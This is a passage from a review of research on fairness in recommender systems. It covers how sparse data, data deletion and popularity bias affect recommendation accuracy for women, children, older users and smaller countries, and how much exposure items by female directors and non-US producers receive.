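A difference in taste between women and men barely affected accuracy when students rated both kinds of subject equally often. The paper's fairness measure tripled, from 0.20 to 0.59, as that difference grew. The measure compares how often the model predicts that each gender will like each kind of subject, so it rises even when the model correctly predicts that they like different things.

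The much larger errors in the top half of the table have two possible causes. Students there have rated only 42 to 46 subjects on average, compared with 80 in the bottom half, and their ratings are less evenly spread. Within the top half, the amount of data falls by only 9% as the error rises, so the uneven spread more likely explains that rise.

The rise in value unfairness is harder to interpret because, with a 1% chance of rating, each science subject has ratings from about three women. An average error over three ratings is very noisy, so chance could account for much of the increase. As in Yao and Huang's simulation, women and men have equal amounts of data throughout.

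### Deleting real ratings

Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR require organisations to use only the personal data they need, a principle called data minimization. To test how this affects recommenders, researchers delete most of each user's interactions and retrain the model on the rest. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (2020) introduced this approach and found that recommendations could stay accurate with less data, though some users lost more accuracy than others.

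In *Legal but Unfair*, Bufi, Paparella and colleagues (2025) studied gaps between demographic groups by limiting the number of training ratings per user. They took 2,500 MovieLens 1M users with at least 45 ratings each and kept a random 30% of these users, as if the rest had refused consent. They did the same with Ambar, a music dataset. They trained five recommenders on 1, 3, 7, 15 or up to 100 ratings per user and compared the results with training on all the available ratings. The hidden test ratings stayed the same throughout, so shorter training profiles did not change the scoring.

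The table shows the results for matrix factorization on MovieLens when the ratings to keep were chosen at random. The last row and last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Ratings kept per user | Average NDCG | Gap between women and men | Gap as a share of average NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.004 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 20% |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 20% |
| 15 | 0.092 | 0.013 | 14% |
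| Up to 100 | 0.233 | 0.016 | 7% |
| All | 0.320 | 0.025 | 8% |

Deleting data narrowed the gap only by making recommendations worse for both groups, and more so for the better-served one. The better-served gender had an average NDCG of at most 0.040 with one rating per user, while the worse-served gender had at least 0.295 with all the data. Bufi and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in fairness to the overall fall in accuracy.

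The gap often grew relative to average accuracy. With only seven randomly chosen ratings kept per user, the gap was 17% to 22% of average NDCG for the five recommenders, compared with 8% to 15% on the full data. Whether deleting ratings made the recommenders fairer therefore depends on whether fairness is measured by the absolute or the relative gap.

Keeping 15 ratings also gives every woman and man a training profile of the same length, since everyone had at least 45 ratings. Any remaining gap can't come from differences in training profile size, but it could come from the smaller number of women, differences in taste, or chance. The experiment had only about 750 MovieLens users, of whom perhaps 200 were women. If individual NDCG scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.016 on average. This chance gap shrinks when nearly everyone scores close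 to zero, because scores then vary less.

### Which ratings remain

Accuracy and the gap between women and men depended on which ratings each profile contained as well as how many. When Bufi and colleagues kept each person's 15 most popular films instead of a random 15, matrix factorization averaged an NDCG of 0.244, compared with 0.092 for the random films. The gap between women and men was 0.050, nearly four times as large as with random films and twice as large as with the full data.

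On MovieLens, the gap was wider than with the full data in 20 of the 175 combinations of recommender, selection rule and number of ratings. In all 20, the selection rule kept either the most popular films or each user's favourites. Seven of the 20 used a variational autoencoder, which is a neural network, and six used matrix factorization, but only one used EASE, a linear model of which items people tend to use together.

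The gap narrowed less consistently on Ambar, where users were grouped by continent. It widened in 41 of 150 combinations, most of all when the researchers kept users' lowest ratings. With 15 of these per user, matrix factorization had an average NDCG of 0.066 and an average gap between continents of 0.125, almost twice as large. A continent with very few users may have produced much of that gap.

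Some of the variation on Ambar must be noise. The median user had 74 ratings before the researchers set any aside for testing, so a limit of 100 removed nothing from most profiles. Even so, the measured gap at that limit ranged from 23% below to 21% above its full-data value.

### Adding ratings step by step

In *Fairness Implications of Data Minimization in Deep Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Sonboli and colleagues (2026) started three neural recommenders with a random 5% of the MovieLens 1M training data and added more in steps. At each step, they simulated asking every user about 20 films and added any interactions the user had with those films in the training data. They compared four ways of choosing the films: by highest prediction, by a mix of the highest and lowest predictions, by popularity, and almost at random.

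As the data grew, recommendations became more accurate, but the gaps in accuracy between groups widened. With LightGCN (a recommender that passes information between connected users and items) and films chosen by highest prediction, the NDCG gap between women and men rose from 0.038 after one step to 0.079 after five. The gap between users over and under 45 rose from 0.033 to 0.083. Both gaps were larger after five steps than after one for every recommender and every way of choosing films, then stayed roughly stable. Random selection produced the smallest gaps and generally the least accurate recommendations.

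Li and colleagues conclude that these ways of collecting data harm fairness between users. Their results also fit the pattern Bufi and colleagues found on MovieLens, since the gaps were smallest when the system had little data and served everyone badly.

Adding data this way also widens the difference in profile size between men and women. Women in the filtered dataset averaged 156 interactions and men 185. The average man therefore had only about one more training interaction than the average woman in the initial 5% sample, but about 23 more in the full training set. This could contribute to the growing gap, but so could the general rise in scores, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

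### From cause to size

These experiments provide causal evidence because the researchers chose what to change. In the simulations, changing only which truthful ratings the system received increased its errors. In the deletion experiments, real people got less accurate recommendations when the model had far fewer of their ratings.

None of the experiments shortened only one group's profiles, which would most directly test whether having less data than another group causes a gap in prediction error. Researchers could, for example, delete women's ratings in stages, leave men's untouched, and measure both groups' errors on the same hidden ratings after each deletion. Repeating the test with the groups swapped would show whether women and men lose the same amount of accuracy from the same loss of data.

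The simulations are also a poor guide to the size of real gaps because their imbalances are so strong. In Cho and colleagues' simulation, students are 7 to 20 times as likely to have rated their own gender's subjects as the other's. The same paper estimates that in MovieLens 1M, men had rated 5.3% of the films in genres such as action and war, and 3.7% of those in genres such as musicals and romance. Women had rated 3.7% and 4.6%, respectively. The largest of these ratios is about 1.4 to 1.

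Differences in taste were small too. For the action and war set, 63% of men's ratings and 62% of women's were favourable. For the musicals and romance set, the figures were 52% and 60%. These estimates cover only films that people chose to rate, so men and women may differ more in what they would think of the rest.

Imbalances in real data can be stronger for particular genres. In Cho and colleagues' sample from Last.fm 360K, men were about five times as likely to have a recorded interaction with a hip-hop artist as with a musicals artist, while women were about equally likely to have either.

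## Do groups with less data get worse recommendations in real datasets?

Deleting most of a person's records makes their recommendations less accurate, but this doesn't show whether women, older people or other groups with less data get worse recommendations in practice. To check, researchers audit ordinary recommenders by training them on a real dataset and comparing average accuracy between groups. These audits have usually found lower accuracy for women than for men. Results for age vary between datasets, and some groups with little data have received more accurate recommendations than the majority.

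### Women and men

Ekstrand and Pera (2017), in *The Demographics of Cool*, tested collaborative filtering in two domains and found that several methods were more accurate for the dominant demographic groups. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, examined film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from Last.fm, and found that accuracy differed significantly between women and men in both datasets and between age groups in one of them. The differences matched group sizes "sometimes, but not always". Neophytou and colleagues reproduced and extended this study and found that recommendations were less accurate for women than for men.

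Melchiorre and colleagues published detailed figures for their Last.fm sample. Women are 22% of the users and have shorter profiles on average. The researchers trained five personalised recommenders and also tried recommending the ten most popular tracks to everyone. The last column is calculated from their averages.

| Recommender | NDCG, women | NDCG, men | Women's score relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
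| Most popular tracks | 0.049 | 0.045 | 9% higher |
| BPR (matrix factorization trained to rank) | 0.117 | 0.129 | 9% lower |
| MultiVAE (neural network) | 0.173 | 0.197 | 12% lower |
| ALS (matrix factorization) | 0.205 | 0.251 | 18% lower |
| ItemKNN (tracks with similar audiences) | 0.259 | 0.313 | 17% lower |
| SLIM (linear model of related tracks) | 0.315 | 0.378 | 17% lower |

All five personalised recommenders were significantly more accurate for men. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in a sample this large. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, chance would produce an average gap of only about 0.004 between groups of these sizes. But part of the gap may come from the scoring, because men had more hidden tracks that a recommendation list could match.

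SLIM was the most accurate model and had the largest gap in NDCG between men and women, 0.063. Melchiorre and colleagues conclude that the more accurate algorithms are less fair. The pattern is weaker in relative terms, since women's scores are 17% or 18% below men's under each of the three most accurate models. Women also score slightly higher with SLIM than men do with any other model in the table. Switching from SLIM to BPR would narrow the gap but cut women's average NDCG from 0.315 to 0.117.

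The models made recommendations for users who were not in the training data, using 80% of each user's tracks as input. The average woman therefore supplied about 81 tracks and the average man about 122. Women would have had this disadvantage even if they had made up half of the training users, so the audit combines the effects of there being fewer women and of women having shorter profiles.

Recommending popular tracks worked slightly better for women than for men. Recall was significantly higher for women (0.051) than for men (0.041), but the difference in NDCG was not statistically significant. Melchiorre and colleagues infer that women in the sample listen to slightly more popular music. Women were therefore at a disadvantage only when recommendations were personalised.

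### Older listeners and smaller countries

Neophytou and colleagues found that recommendation accuracy fell steadily with users' age. This fits their Last.fm data, in which older listeners were more often light users than younger ones. But older listeners also have less mainstream tastes, so light use, taste, or both could explain the trend.

Recommendations were also more accurate for people from countries with more members in the data, but accuracy showed no similar trend with national income. A recommender has more data on a listener's local artists when many other members play them, and it may have very little on artists who are famous only in a country with a few dozen members.

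Country is a better test of group size than gender because it allows comparisons among many groups instead of just two. It also helps separate the effect of group size from that of profile size. In Melchiorre and colleagues' Last.fm dataset, Americans are the largest national group but average 6,391 different tracks each, while people from countries with fewer than 2,000 users average 7,524. If the same is true of the data that Neophytou and colleagues used, short profiles can't explain the lower accuracy for countries with few users.

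Other differences between countries could still affect recommendation quality. For example, a country with many Last.fm members may also have artists with large audiences abroad, and data from those audiences improves recommendations for listeners at home.

### Children

Children are a minority in most of the datasets that record age. *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2025) compared them with adults in MovieLens 1M (films), a set of Last.fm listening histories, and Book-Crossing (books). Children were about 4% of users in the film and book tests and 18% in the music test.

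The table shows results for a matrix factorization model. An item's popularity is its number of users divided by that of the most-used item, and the table gives the average over each group's profiles. The profile figures are for the data before the final filters.

| Data and age group | Different items per profile | Average popularity of those items | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, under 18 | 123 | 0.263 | 0.292 |
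| Films, 18–49 | 174 | 0.282 | 0.322 |
| Films, 50 and over | 127 | 0.260 | 0.302 |
| Music, 12–16 | 1,244 | 0.079 | 0.038 |
| Music, 17–29 | 1,462 | 0.064 | 0.030 |
| Music, 30–65 | 1,815 | 0.046 | 0.026 |
| Books, under 18 | 4.5 | 0.057 | 0.106 |
| Books, 18–49 | 11.9 | 0.071 | 0.080 |
| Books, 50–65 | 11.4 | 0.076 | 0.060 |

In the film data, the two smaller age groups have shorter profiles than people aged 18 to 49 and get significantly less accurate recommendations, as the theory would predict.

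The order is reversed in the music data, where children have the fewest different tracks and the most accurate recommendations, while listeners over 30 have the most tracks and the least accurate ones. But children have the most total plays, averaging 6,341 per yearly profile, compared with 4,758 for people aged 17 to 29 and 4,174 for older listeners. They repeat tracks more often, which may have helped their accuracy in the test, since Ungruh and colleagues dropped any track that a person had played only once.

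Children have book profiles less than half as long as adults', yet their recommendations were not significantly different in accuracy from those for people aged 18 to 49. Readers over 50 received significantly less accurate recommendations than both groups, although their profiles are nearly as long as those of younger adults. However, only about 10% of the children remained in the comparison, compared with 21% of everyone else, after filters required at least five interactions per user and per book. The test therefore excluded the children with the least data, who might have received the worst recommendations.

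Earlier in 2025, *The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children*, by Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, found a similar advantage for children in another Last.fm dataset. Only 1,215 of the 18,065 users were children, but matrix factorization gave them an average NDCG of 0.027, compared with 0.019 for people aged 17 to 29 and 0.017 for older adults. The researchers attribute this to children liking popular music. With a graph-based recommender, the differences in NDCG were not significant.

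Neither item popularity nor profile length explains the differences in accuracy between age groups in all three datasets. Popularity could explain the music results, since groups that listen to more popular tracks get more accurate recommendations. But in the book data, the group with the least popular books has the highest score. Groups with longer profiles get more accurate recommendations only in the film data.

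### Do adults crowd out children's tastes?

A majority can dominate what a model learns, as in the block example, where the model stored only the majority's pattern. If adults' records were keeping a model from learning children's tastes, training only on children's records might give children better recommendations.

Ungruh and colleagues tested this in the three-dataset study. With matrix factorization, children's NDCG fell from 0.292 to 0.197 for films, from 0.038 to 0.033 for music and from 0.106 to 0.034 for books. In the earlier Last.fm study, the score hardly changed with matrix factorization but fell from 0.015 to 0.003 with the graph-based recommender.

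Children therefore gained more from adults' data than they lost to adults' influence. This agrees with Rolf and colleagues' finding that a group can benefit from other groups' records. But removing the adults also removed most of the training data, so adults' tastes may still skew children's recommendations. A better test would replace the adults' records with an equal number from other children, but these datasets don't contain that many.

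### How much does usage explain?

Neophytou and colleagues compared how well several user characteristics predicted the accuracy of recommendations. The strongest predictor was how much a person had used the service, followed by the popularity of what they consumed. Both vary between demographic groups, so they could account for some of the accuracy gaps by age and gender.

A strong predictor of accuracy for individuals can still explain little of a gap between groups. The part of the gap that usage explains is the rate at which accuracy rises with usage, multiplied by the difference in usage between the groups. In the Last.fm sample, the average man has about one and a half times as many tracks as the average woman, or 0.6 of a doubling. For this difference to explain the whole gap between men and women with SLIM, NDCG would have to rise by about 0.1 with each doubling of profile length.

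An early analysis of MovieLens 1M by Ekstrand's group tried to remove the effect of profile size. The researchers averaged each person's NDCG over several algorithms and fitted a line relating the square root of that average to the logarithm of the number of ratings. They then subtracted each person's predicted score from their actual score. After this correction, men's recommendations were still more accurate than women's, and differences by age remained.

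The correction for profile size probably removed too much of the gender gap. Men have more ratings and more accurate recommendations, and the fitted line did not account for gender. If men's scores were higher for some other reason, the correction would wrongly remove part of that advantage as an effect of their longer profiles. The remaining gap is therefore evidence that profile size does not fully explain the difference on MovieLens, though fitting a curve of a different shape might have left a smaller gap.

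### Niche tastes and popular items

Collaborative filtering works best for people whose tastes many others share. On Last.fm, listeners with the least mainstream tastes get less accurate recommendations than other listeners. A group could therefore have low average accuracy because more of its members have unusual tastes, even if its members have long profiles.

*The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri and Burke, 2019) studies this question with two measures that don't depend on hidden ratings. Popularity lift is the percentage by which recommended films are more popular, on average, than the films in a person's profile. Miscalibration is the distance between the genre mixes of the profile and the recommendations, from 0 for a perfect match to 1.

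On MovieLens 1M, four of the five methods tested gave women higher popularity lift than men, meaning a larger increase in popularity from the films in their profiles to the films recommended to them. With ItemKNN, the lift was 176% for women and 158% for men, and miscalibration was 0.42 for women and 0.37 for men. With SVD++, a form of matrix factorization, the two groups had the same lift and nearly the same miscalibration, so the gap between groups depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

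Part of the difference in lift comes from users' profiles. If two people receive the same list, the one whose profile contains less popular films has the higher lift. When everyone received the most popular films, the lift was 191% for women and 171% for men. If the lists were essentially the same, this implies that the films in women's profiles were about 7% less popular on average.

Women seem to prefer slightly less popular items than men do on MovieLens and slightly more popular ones in the Last.fm sample, yet their personalised recommendations are less accurate than men's in both. A taste for niche items could contribute to the gap on MovieLens, but it can't explain both gaps.

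### When the test favours popular items

A group with popular tastes can also score higher because of how recommendations are tested. Evaluators treat items without a recorded interaction as irrelevant, so a popular film is more likely to count as a hit than an obscure one the person would have liked just as much.

A list with no personalisation can score well. In Abdollahpouri and Burke's MovieLens test, a list of the most popular films had a precision of 0.182, compared with 0.122 for SVD++ and 0.107 for another matrix factorization model, although both models had been tuned for precision. Recommendations for a group that mostly watches popular films will therefore tend to score highly in such a test, even if the recommender has learned little about the individual tastes of the group's members.

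The unpersonalised list is also a useful baseline for comparing groups. In the MovieLens data that Ungruh and colleagues used, the most popular films matched the hidden ratings of people aged 18 to 49 better than those of children, with an NDCG of 0.174 against 0.129, a difference of 35%. With matrix factorization, the difference was only 10%. Personalisation therefore reduced the children's disadvantage, most of which was already present in the unpersonalised list. For women on Last.fm, personalisation turned a small advantage into a disadvantage.

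Results about popularity bias can depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. In *Reproducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2024) reran three studies that had asked whether recommenders push popular items more strongly on people with niche tastes. The original studies found this effect for films and books, but no clear difference for music. Daniil and colleagues swapped the datasets, algorithms, ways of grouping users and evaluation strategies between the studies. All four affected the results, and the evaluation strategy accounted for much of the disagreement. Some algorithms trained on the same data showed popularity bias under one evaluation strategy and none under another.

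### Inconsistent ratings

Some people may be harder to predict because of how they rate, whatever the length of their profiles. *Investigating Potential Factors Associated with Gender Discrimination in Collaborative Recommender Systems* (2020) defines two measures to test this alongside profile size:

- **Profile anomaly** is how far a person's ratings tend to be from those of other people who rated the same items.
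- **Profile entropy** is how varied a person's ratings are. Someone who gives every film four stars has an entropy of zero, and someone who uses all five ratings equally often has the highest possible entropy.

A low-entropy profile gives a system little information about which films the person prefers. *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), a dissertation that covers the same analysis, reports that men's profiles were larger than women's and had higher entropy. Men's ratings may therefore be more informative as well as more numerous.

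Anomaly is harder to interpret as a separate cause. On MovieLens, most of the other people who rated a film are men, so a woman whose ratings are typical of women can look anomalous. The same ratings could look normal if women were the majority. A high anomaly score may therefore result from belonging to a small group, which the measure was supposed to separate from rating behaviour.

Inconsistent star ratings also can't explain the gap on Last.fm, where people play tracks without rating them. Women's listening could be less predictable in some other way, but a researcher would need a different measure to show it.

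### Why regression can't settle the cause

A regression could predict how accurate each person's recommendations are from their gender, age, profile size, taste and consistency together. It could describe which of these characteristics go with accurate recommendations, but it couldn't show how much of a gap between groups comes from sparse data.

Profile length may be a result of good recommendations as well as a cause. Suppose a film service gives women worse recommendations for a reason unrelated to the amount of data, and profile length has no effect on accuracy. Half of each gender are keen film fans, whose tastes are easier to predict and who build long profiles regardless of how good the recommendations are. The other half are casual users, who build long profiles only if they get good recommendations.

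| | Profile | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Keen men | Long | 0.34 |
| Casual men | Long | 0.30 |
| Keen women | Long | 0.30 |
| Casual women | Short | 0.26 |

The average is 0.32 for men and 0.28 for women, a gap of 0.04. A regression on gender and profile length would compare men and women with long profiles, who average 0.32 and 0.30 respectively. It would therefore attribute half of the gap to women's shorter profiles, although profile length did not affect anyone's recommendations. The error arises because all the women with long profiles are keen fans, but only some of the men with long profiles are.

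The regression can also understate the effect of profile size. If women's short profiles caused the gap but the regression used an inaccurate measure of profile size, it would attribute part of the effect to gender. Total plays, for example, are a poor measure of how many different tracks a model has to learn from.

The results are even harder to interpret because the predictors are correlated. On MovieLens, people with less interest in popular films tend to have rated more films, so a regression that includes usage but omits taste will give a different estimate for usage than one that includes both. Neophytou and colleagues' ranking of predictors by strength shows which are useful for prediction, but changing any of the predictors could change the ranking.

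Group size is the hardest factor to isolate. In a dataset where women are the minority, every woman belongs to the smaller group, so a regression on individual users can't separate the effect of being a woman from the effect of belonging to the smaller group. Data from a service with more women than men would help, and Melchiorre and colleagues mention Pinterest as an example. If recommendations there were less accurate for men, group size would become a more likely explanation, although Pinterest would also differ from the original service in many other ways.

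### Recommenders built on language models

A recommender built on a large language model can take a person's history or a written request as text and generate a list of titles. It can use what it learned about films or music from other text, so a short profile may reduce its accuracy less than that of a model trained only on an interaction matrix. But its training text may cover some groups' tastes better than others', and counting a group's recorded interactions would not reveal this.

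Many audits of language-model recommenders test whether the list changes when the prompt mentions a demographic group. *HALF* (2025) compares each group's list with the list for a neutral prompt using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of titles the two lists share divided by the number of distinct titles across both. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the similarity for minors was 0.224 when the prompt asked for recent titles and 0.245 when it asked for top-rated ones. If the lists were the same length, they shared roughly 37% and 39% of their titles, respectively.

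Such a change in recommendations may be appropriate, since a child and an adult should get different films. Part of the difference may also be random, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. *FAIDER* (November 2026) limits this randomness by making the model choose its most likely output. The study tests two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and measures how much the meaning of the recommendation list shifts when only the user's gender changes in the prompt.

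A model could pass these tests and still serve one group badly. If it ignored gender and gave everyone films that mostly men like, its lists would not change with the user's gender, but women would get less suitable recommendations. The tests only detect whether a model uses a demographic cue, so an accuracy audit is needed to check whether people get items they want.

Recent work has extended the first kind of test to more groups. In *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems*, Sah, Lian and Zhang (2026) built a benchmark for films and music with eight demographic attributes and 31 categories. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) also tests cues that only imply a person's group, and compares the meaning of the resulting lists instead of just counting matching words.

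*Stairway to Fairness* measured language models' accuracy by group, including for job seekers. Rampisela reports that the 523 job seekers in the test were divided by degree, field of study and years of experience into 36 groups, with a median of seven people. The music data had 16,611 test users in 29 groups, the smallest with one person. Comparisons on a single attribute are more reliable, but the smallest combined groups are too small to show whether scarce data leads to worse recommendations.

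### Two services supply most of the evidence

The audits of women and men by Ekstrand, Neophytou, Melchiorre and their colleagues all use MovieLens, Last.fm or both. So do the studies of children, apart from the Book-Crossing test. *FAIDER* adds Amazon film and television data but still uses MovieLens 1M and gender. Ungruh and colleagues replaced an unavailable Last.fm dataset with listening histories that also come from Last.fm.

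Studies of MovieLens 1M that agree may provide less support than they seem to, because they all use data from the same people, including about 1,700 women and 222 people under 18. If those women have unusual tastes, every audit of the dataset will find the same gap. The members joined in 2000, so the data also can't show how people choose films on a modern streaming service.

None of these audits measured accuracy on a live service. In an offline test, a recommendation counts as accurate if it matches what a person went on to rate or play, which may differ from what they would have enjoyed or benefited from. In *When Preference Is Not Enough*, Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2026) question whether matching past consumption is an adequate standard for children.

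People can also be treated unequally for reasons unrelated to sparse data. Melchiorre and colleagues describe research by Lambrecht and Tucker on job adverts that Facebook showed to men more often than to women. Young women were more expensive for advertisers to reach, so an algorithm that minimised costs showed the adverts to more men. Collecting more data about women would not have removed that price difference.

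## What happens to items made by smaller groups?

Data can be sparse for a group of makers in the same ways as for a group of users, but the resulting errors affect more people. An error in a user's vector affects that person's recommendations, while an error in an item's vector affects its predicted score for every user.

### How few ratings lower an item's score

The regression argument for users also applies to items if the user vectors are known, so a film with 20 ratings has about ten times the estimation error of a film with 200. Regularization again pulls the estimate towards the average.

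The effect is easiest to see in the item offset, which measures how far above or below average people rate an item. With a penalty of λ = 20, the model multiplies the average deviation by *n*/(*n* + 20), where *n* is the item's number of ratings. Suppose readers rate three books each 0.6 stars above average, but they have different numbers of ratings.

| Number of ratings | Share of the deviation kept | Estimated offset |
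|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0.12 stars |
| 20 | 50% | 0.30 stars |
| 180 | 90% | 0.54 stars |

If two books are equally good but one has 180 ratings and the other has five, the one with 180 will usually rank first. If the average rating is 3.7 stars out of five, a book with five perfect ratings gets an offset of only 0.26 stars, so it still ranks below the book with 180.

Without the penalty, many mediocre books in a large catalogue would reach the top of the list by luck. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star, an average book with five ratings has about a 9% chance of appearing at least 0.6 stars better than it is. The penalty prevents this, but it also moves good books with few ratings down the list. Systems that treat empty cells as zeros pull predictions towards zero, which lowers the scores of rarely used items for nearly everyone.

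Sharma and Karypis's experiments, described earlier, are direct evidence that predictions are worse for items with few ratings. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2025) give indirect evidence in *Structured Conformal Inference for Matrix Completion with Applications to Group Recommender Systems*. They simulated a matrix of 300 users and 300 items, revealed 27,000 of its 90,000 cells, and varied how unevenly those cells were spread across the columns. They calculated ranges that should contain the true values for several users at once 90% of the time.

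The ranges had to be wider when the same amount of data was spread less evenly. Liang and colleagues explain that the model predicts better in densely observed columns. This result also follows from the regression argument. If half the columns had 30 known cells and half had 150, the average estimation error would be 80% higher than if every column had 90.

### When popular items use up the model's patterns

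A model that can store only a few patterns may also leave out rarely used items. Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad (2023), in *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative*, studied this in principal component analysis (PCA), a relative of matrix factorization. PCA fills the empty cells with zeros and keeps a fixed number of the matrix's strongest patterns, called components. It predicts a user's score for an item from that user's records:

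predicted score for item *j* = sum over all items *k* of (similarity of *j* and *k*) × (user's record for *k*)

The sum includes item *j* itself. Liu and colleagues identified two ways this can go wrong, one for unpopular items and one for popular ones.

Predictions for unpopular items are less accurate because the strongest principal components contain little information about them. In a Last.fm dataset with 1,867 users and 1,529 artists, PCA needed an average of 78 components to halve the error for the most popular tenth of artists, but 455 for the least popular tenth. For the artist Claudia Leitte, it needed more than 1,000 components to reduce the error below 20% of its starting value. A practical recommender uses far fewer, so it would retain almost nothing about who listens to her.

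A model recommends popular items poorly when one of its components describes a single item instead of what several items have in common. The item's similarity to itself is then close to 1 and its similarity to everything else is close to 0. The model reproduces existing plays of a popular artist almost perfectly, but it gives everyone who hasn't played that artist a score near zero, whatever else they like. It can therefore have low error on the recorded data and still fail to make useful recommendations.

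Liu and colleagues prove that both problems can become extreme as the number of users grows. The proof assumes that each unpopular item keeps a limited number of users and that the popular items produce strong, distinct patterns. If PCA has as many components as there are popular items, it eventually gives each popular item its own component and predicts zero for all the unpopular ones.

Their remedy, Item-Weighted PCA, gives less popular items more weight when choosing the components. It looks for components that maximise:

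sum over items of (weight × agreement between the item's recorded and predicted columns)

Agreement is the sum of the products of the matching entries. An item's weight is 1 divided by its popularity, which for data of zeros and ones is the square root of its number of users. An item with 100 users gets a weight of 0.1, and one with 10,000 users gets 0.01.

With 32 components, this method's recall of hidden items in lists of 20 was 52% higher than ordinary PCA's on Last.fm and 16% higher on MovieLens. These figures combine popular and unpopular items. Liu and colleagues did not compare demographic groups. The method's benefit to a group of makers would depend on how many of that group's items are unpopular.

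Item weighting may also be too weak to help a small group. In the earlier block example, the majority's pattern counts 16 times as much as the minority's under ordinary PCA. Weighting reduces the ratio to eight, so a model that can represent only one pattern would still drop the minority's items.

### Wrong scores and unequal exposure

Items can also lose exposure when their predicted scores are correct. Suppose a reader has an 80% chance of enjoying one book and a 79% chance of enjoying another, and the system predicts both correctly. If exposure falls with rank in the same way as the points in NDCG, the first book gets 1 unit of exposure and the second gets 0.63. The second book gets 37% less exposure because of a difference of one percentage point in relevance. If the list had room for only the first book, the second would get none.

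The second book's score in this example is already correct, so more data would not help it. More data would help if the reader actually had an 85% chance of enjoying the book and the system had underestimated that chance for lack of ratings. In both cases, lower exposure means fewer future ratings, which can start a feedback loop like those described earlier.

### Female directors and teachers

Boratto, Fenu and Marras (2021), in *Interplay between upsampling and regularization for provider fairness in recommender systems*, measured how recommendations are shared between groups of makers. They start with a group's share of the catalogue, and split the credit when an item has several makers. A film directed by a woman and a man counts as half a film for each gender. They then calculate three other shares from each user's top ten and average them over users:

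- **Relevance** is the group's share of the predicted scores of the ten items.
- **Visibility** is its share of the ten places.
- **Exposure** is its share of the places after giving higher positions more weight.

The disparity is the absolute difference between a group's visibility or exposure and its share of the catalogue. For example, women might teach 17% of a site's courses and two of the ten courses on a list, in ninth and tenth place. Their visibility is 20%, three points above their catalogue share, but their exposure is only 13%, four points below it. Because the disparities are absolute values, 3 and 4, a reader can't tell from them that the two differences are in opposite directions.

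Boratto and colleagues simulated 15 datasets with different minority shares of the catalogue and of the interactions. A matrix factorization model gave minority items a share of relevance close to their share of interactions, whatever their share of the catalogue. A minority with 40% of the interactions, for instance, received about the same share of relevance whether it made 40% or 50% of the items. All three disparities grew as the minority's share of interactions fell further below its share of the catalogue. The effect was clearest for exposure, perhaps because minority items moved down the list before dropping off it.

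This result doesn't show that the predicted scores were wrong. A group with half the items and 40% of the interactions might make items that fewer people want, in which case a 40% share of relevance could be correct. It might also make equally appealing items that users rarely saw, and the disparity measures would give the same result.

The researchers also used two real datasets. Women directed 6.0% of the films in MovieLens 10M, a larger version of the film dataset, but their films had 3.9% of the interactions. In a preliminary test, the model gave them 2.8% of the exposure. About two thirds of the gap between catalogue share and exposure was therefore already in the data, and the recommender added the rest. In a dataset of online courses, women were about 17% of the teachers, weighted by course, and had 12% of the interactions. The researchers guessed teachers' gender from their names,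 so some of these labels may be wrong.

Boratto and colleagues tried to reduce the gap by upsampling, which means adding training records for the smaller group. They either copied real interactions with women's items or invented interactions between those items and users who hadn't used them. They also tried a training penalty equal to the squared difference between women's share of predicted relevance and their share of the catalogue. The table shows the remaining exposure disparity in percentage points.

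| Records added | Courses, no penalty | Courses, penalty | Films, no penalty | Films, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Copies of real interactions | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Invented, any of the group's items | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Invented, mostly its popular items | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

The penalty alone did little for courses. Boratto and colleagues explain that it acts through the minority's interactions, which were too few. The penalty helped after the researchers added invented interactions, but it slightly increased the disparity after they copied real ones.

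For films, copying real interactions lowered average NDCG from 0.034 to 0.030, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.038. For courses, NDCG was 0.015 without any remedy and 0.018 with both. These scores are low, so most recommendations missed the hidden items under every method.

Copying interactions gives the model no new information about who likes a film. It mainly raises the scores of films made by women in general, so a smaller exposure disparity doesn't mean the model is better at predicting who will enjoy them. Too much copying also reversed the disparity, giving items made by women more exposure than their share of the catalogue.

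The extra exposure can also go to only a few makers. Without a remedy, 14% of the courses taught by women appeared in at least one user's top ten. Copying real interactions raised that figure to 29%. Inventing interactions with popular courses left it at 14% even though women's overall share of exposure rose, so the same fraction of their courses received more exposure.

### Films and books from different continents

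*Provider Fairness Across Continents in Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Gómez, Boratto and Salamó, 2022) groups items by where they were produced. In MovieLens 1M, films from smaller industries tend to have fewer ratings. South American films make up 0.25% of the catalogue (about nine films) but have only 0.03% of the ratings, so the average South American film has about an eighth as many ratings as the average film.

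The next table shows each continent's share of the places in lists of 20 films, calculated from the published differences. UserKNN recommends films that similar users liked, and BiasedMF is a matrix factorization model that, like SVD++, predicts star ratings.

| | North America | Europe | Asia | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of catalogue | 69% | 25% | 3.9% | |
| Share of ratings | 77% | 19% | 2.3% | |
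| Most popular films | 88% | 11% | 0.0% | 0.111 |
| UserKNN | 87% | 12% | 0.1% | 0.125 |
| ItemKNN | 88% | 12% | 0.0% | 0.120 |
| BPR | 81% | 16% | 0.9% | 0.140 |
| SVD++ | 62% | 26% | 10.3% | 0.068 |
| BiasedMF | 59% | 26% | 13.1% | 0.059 |

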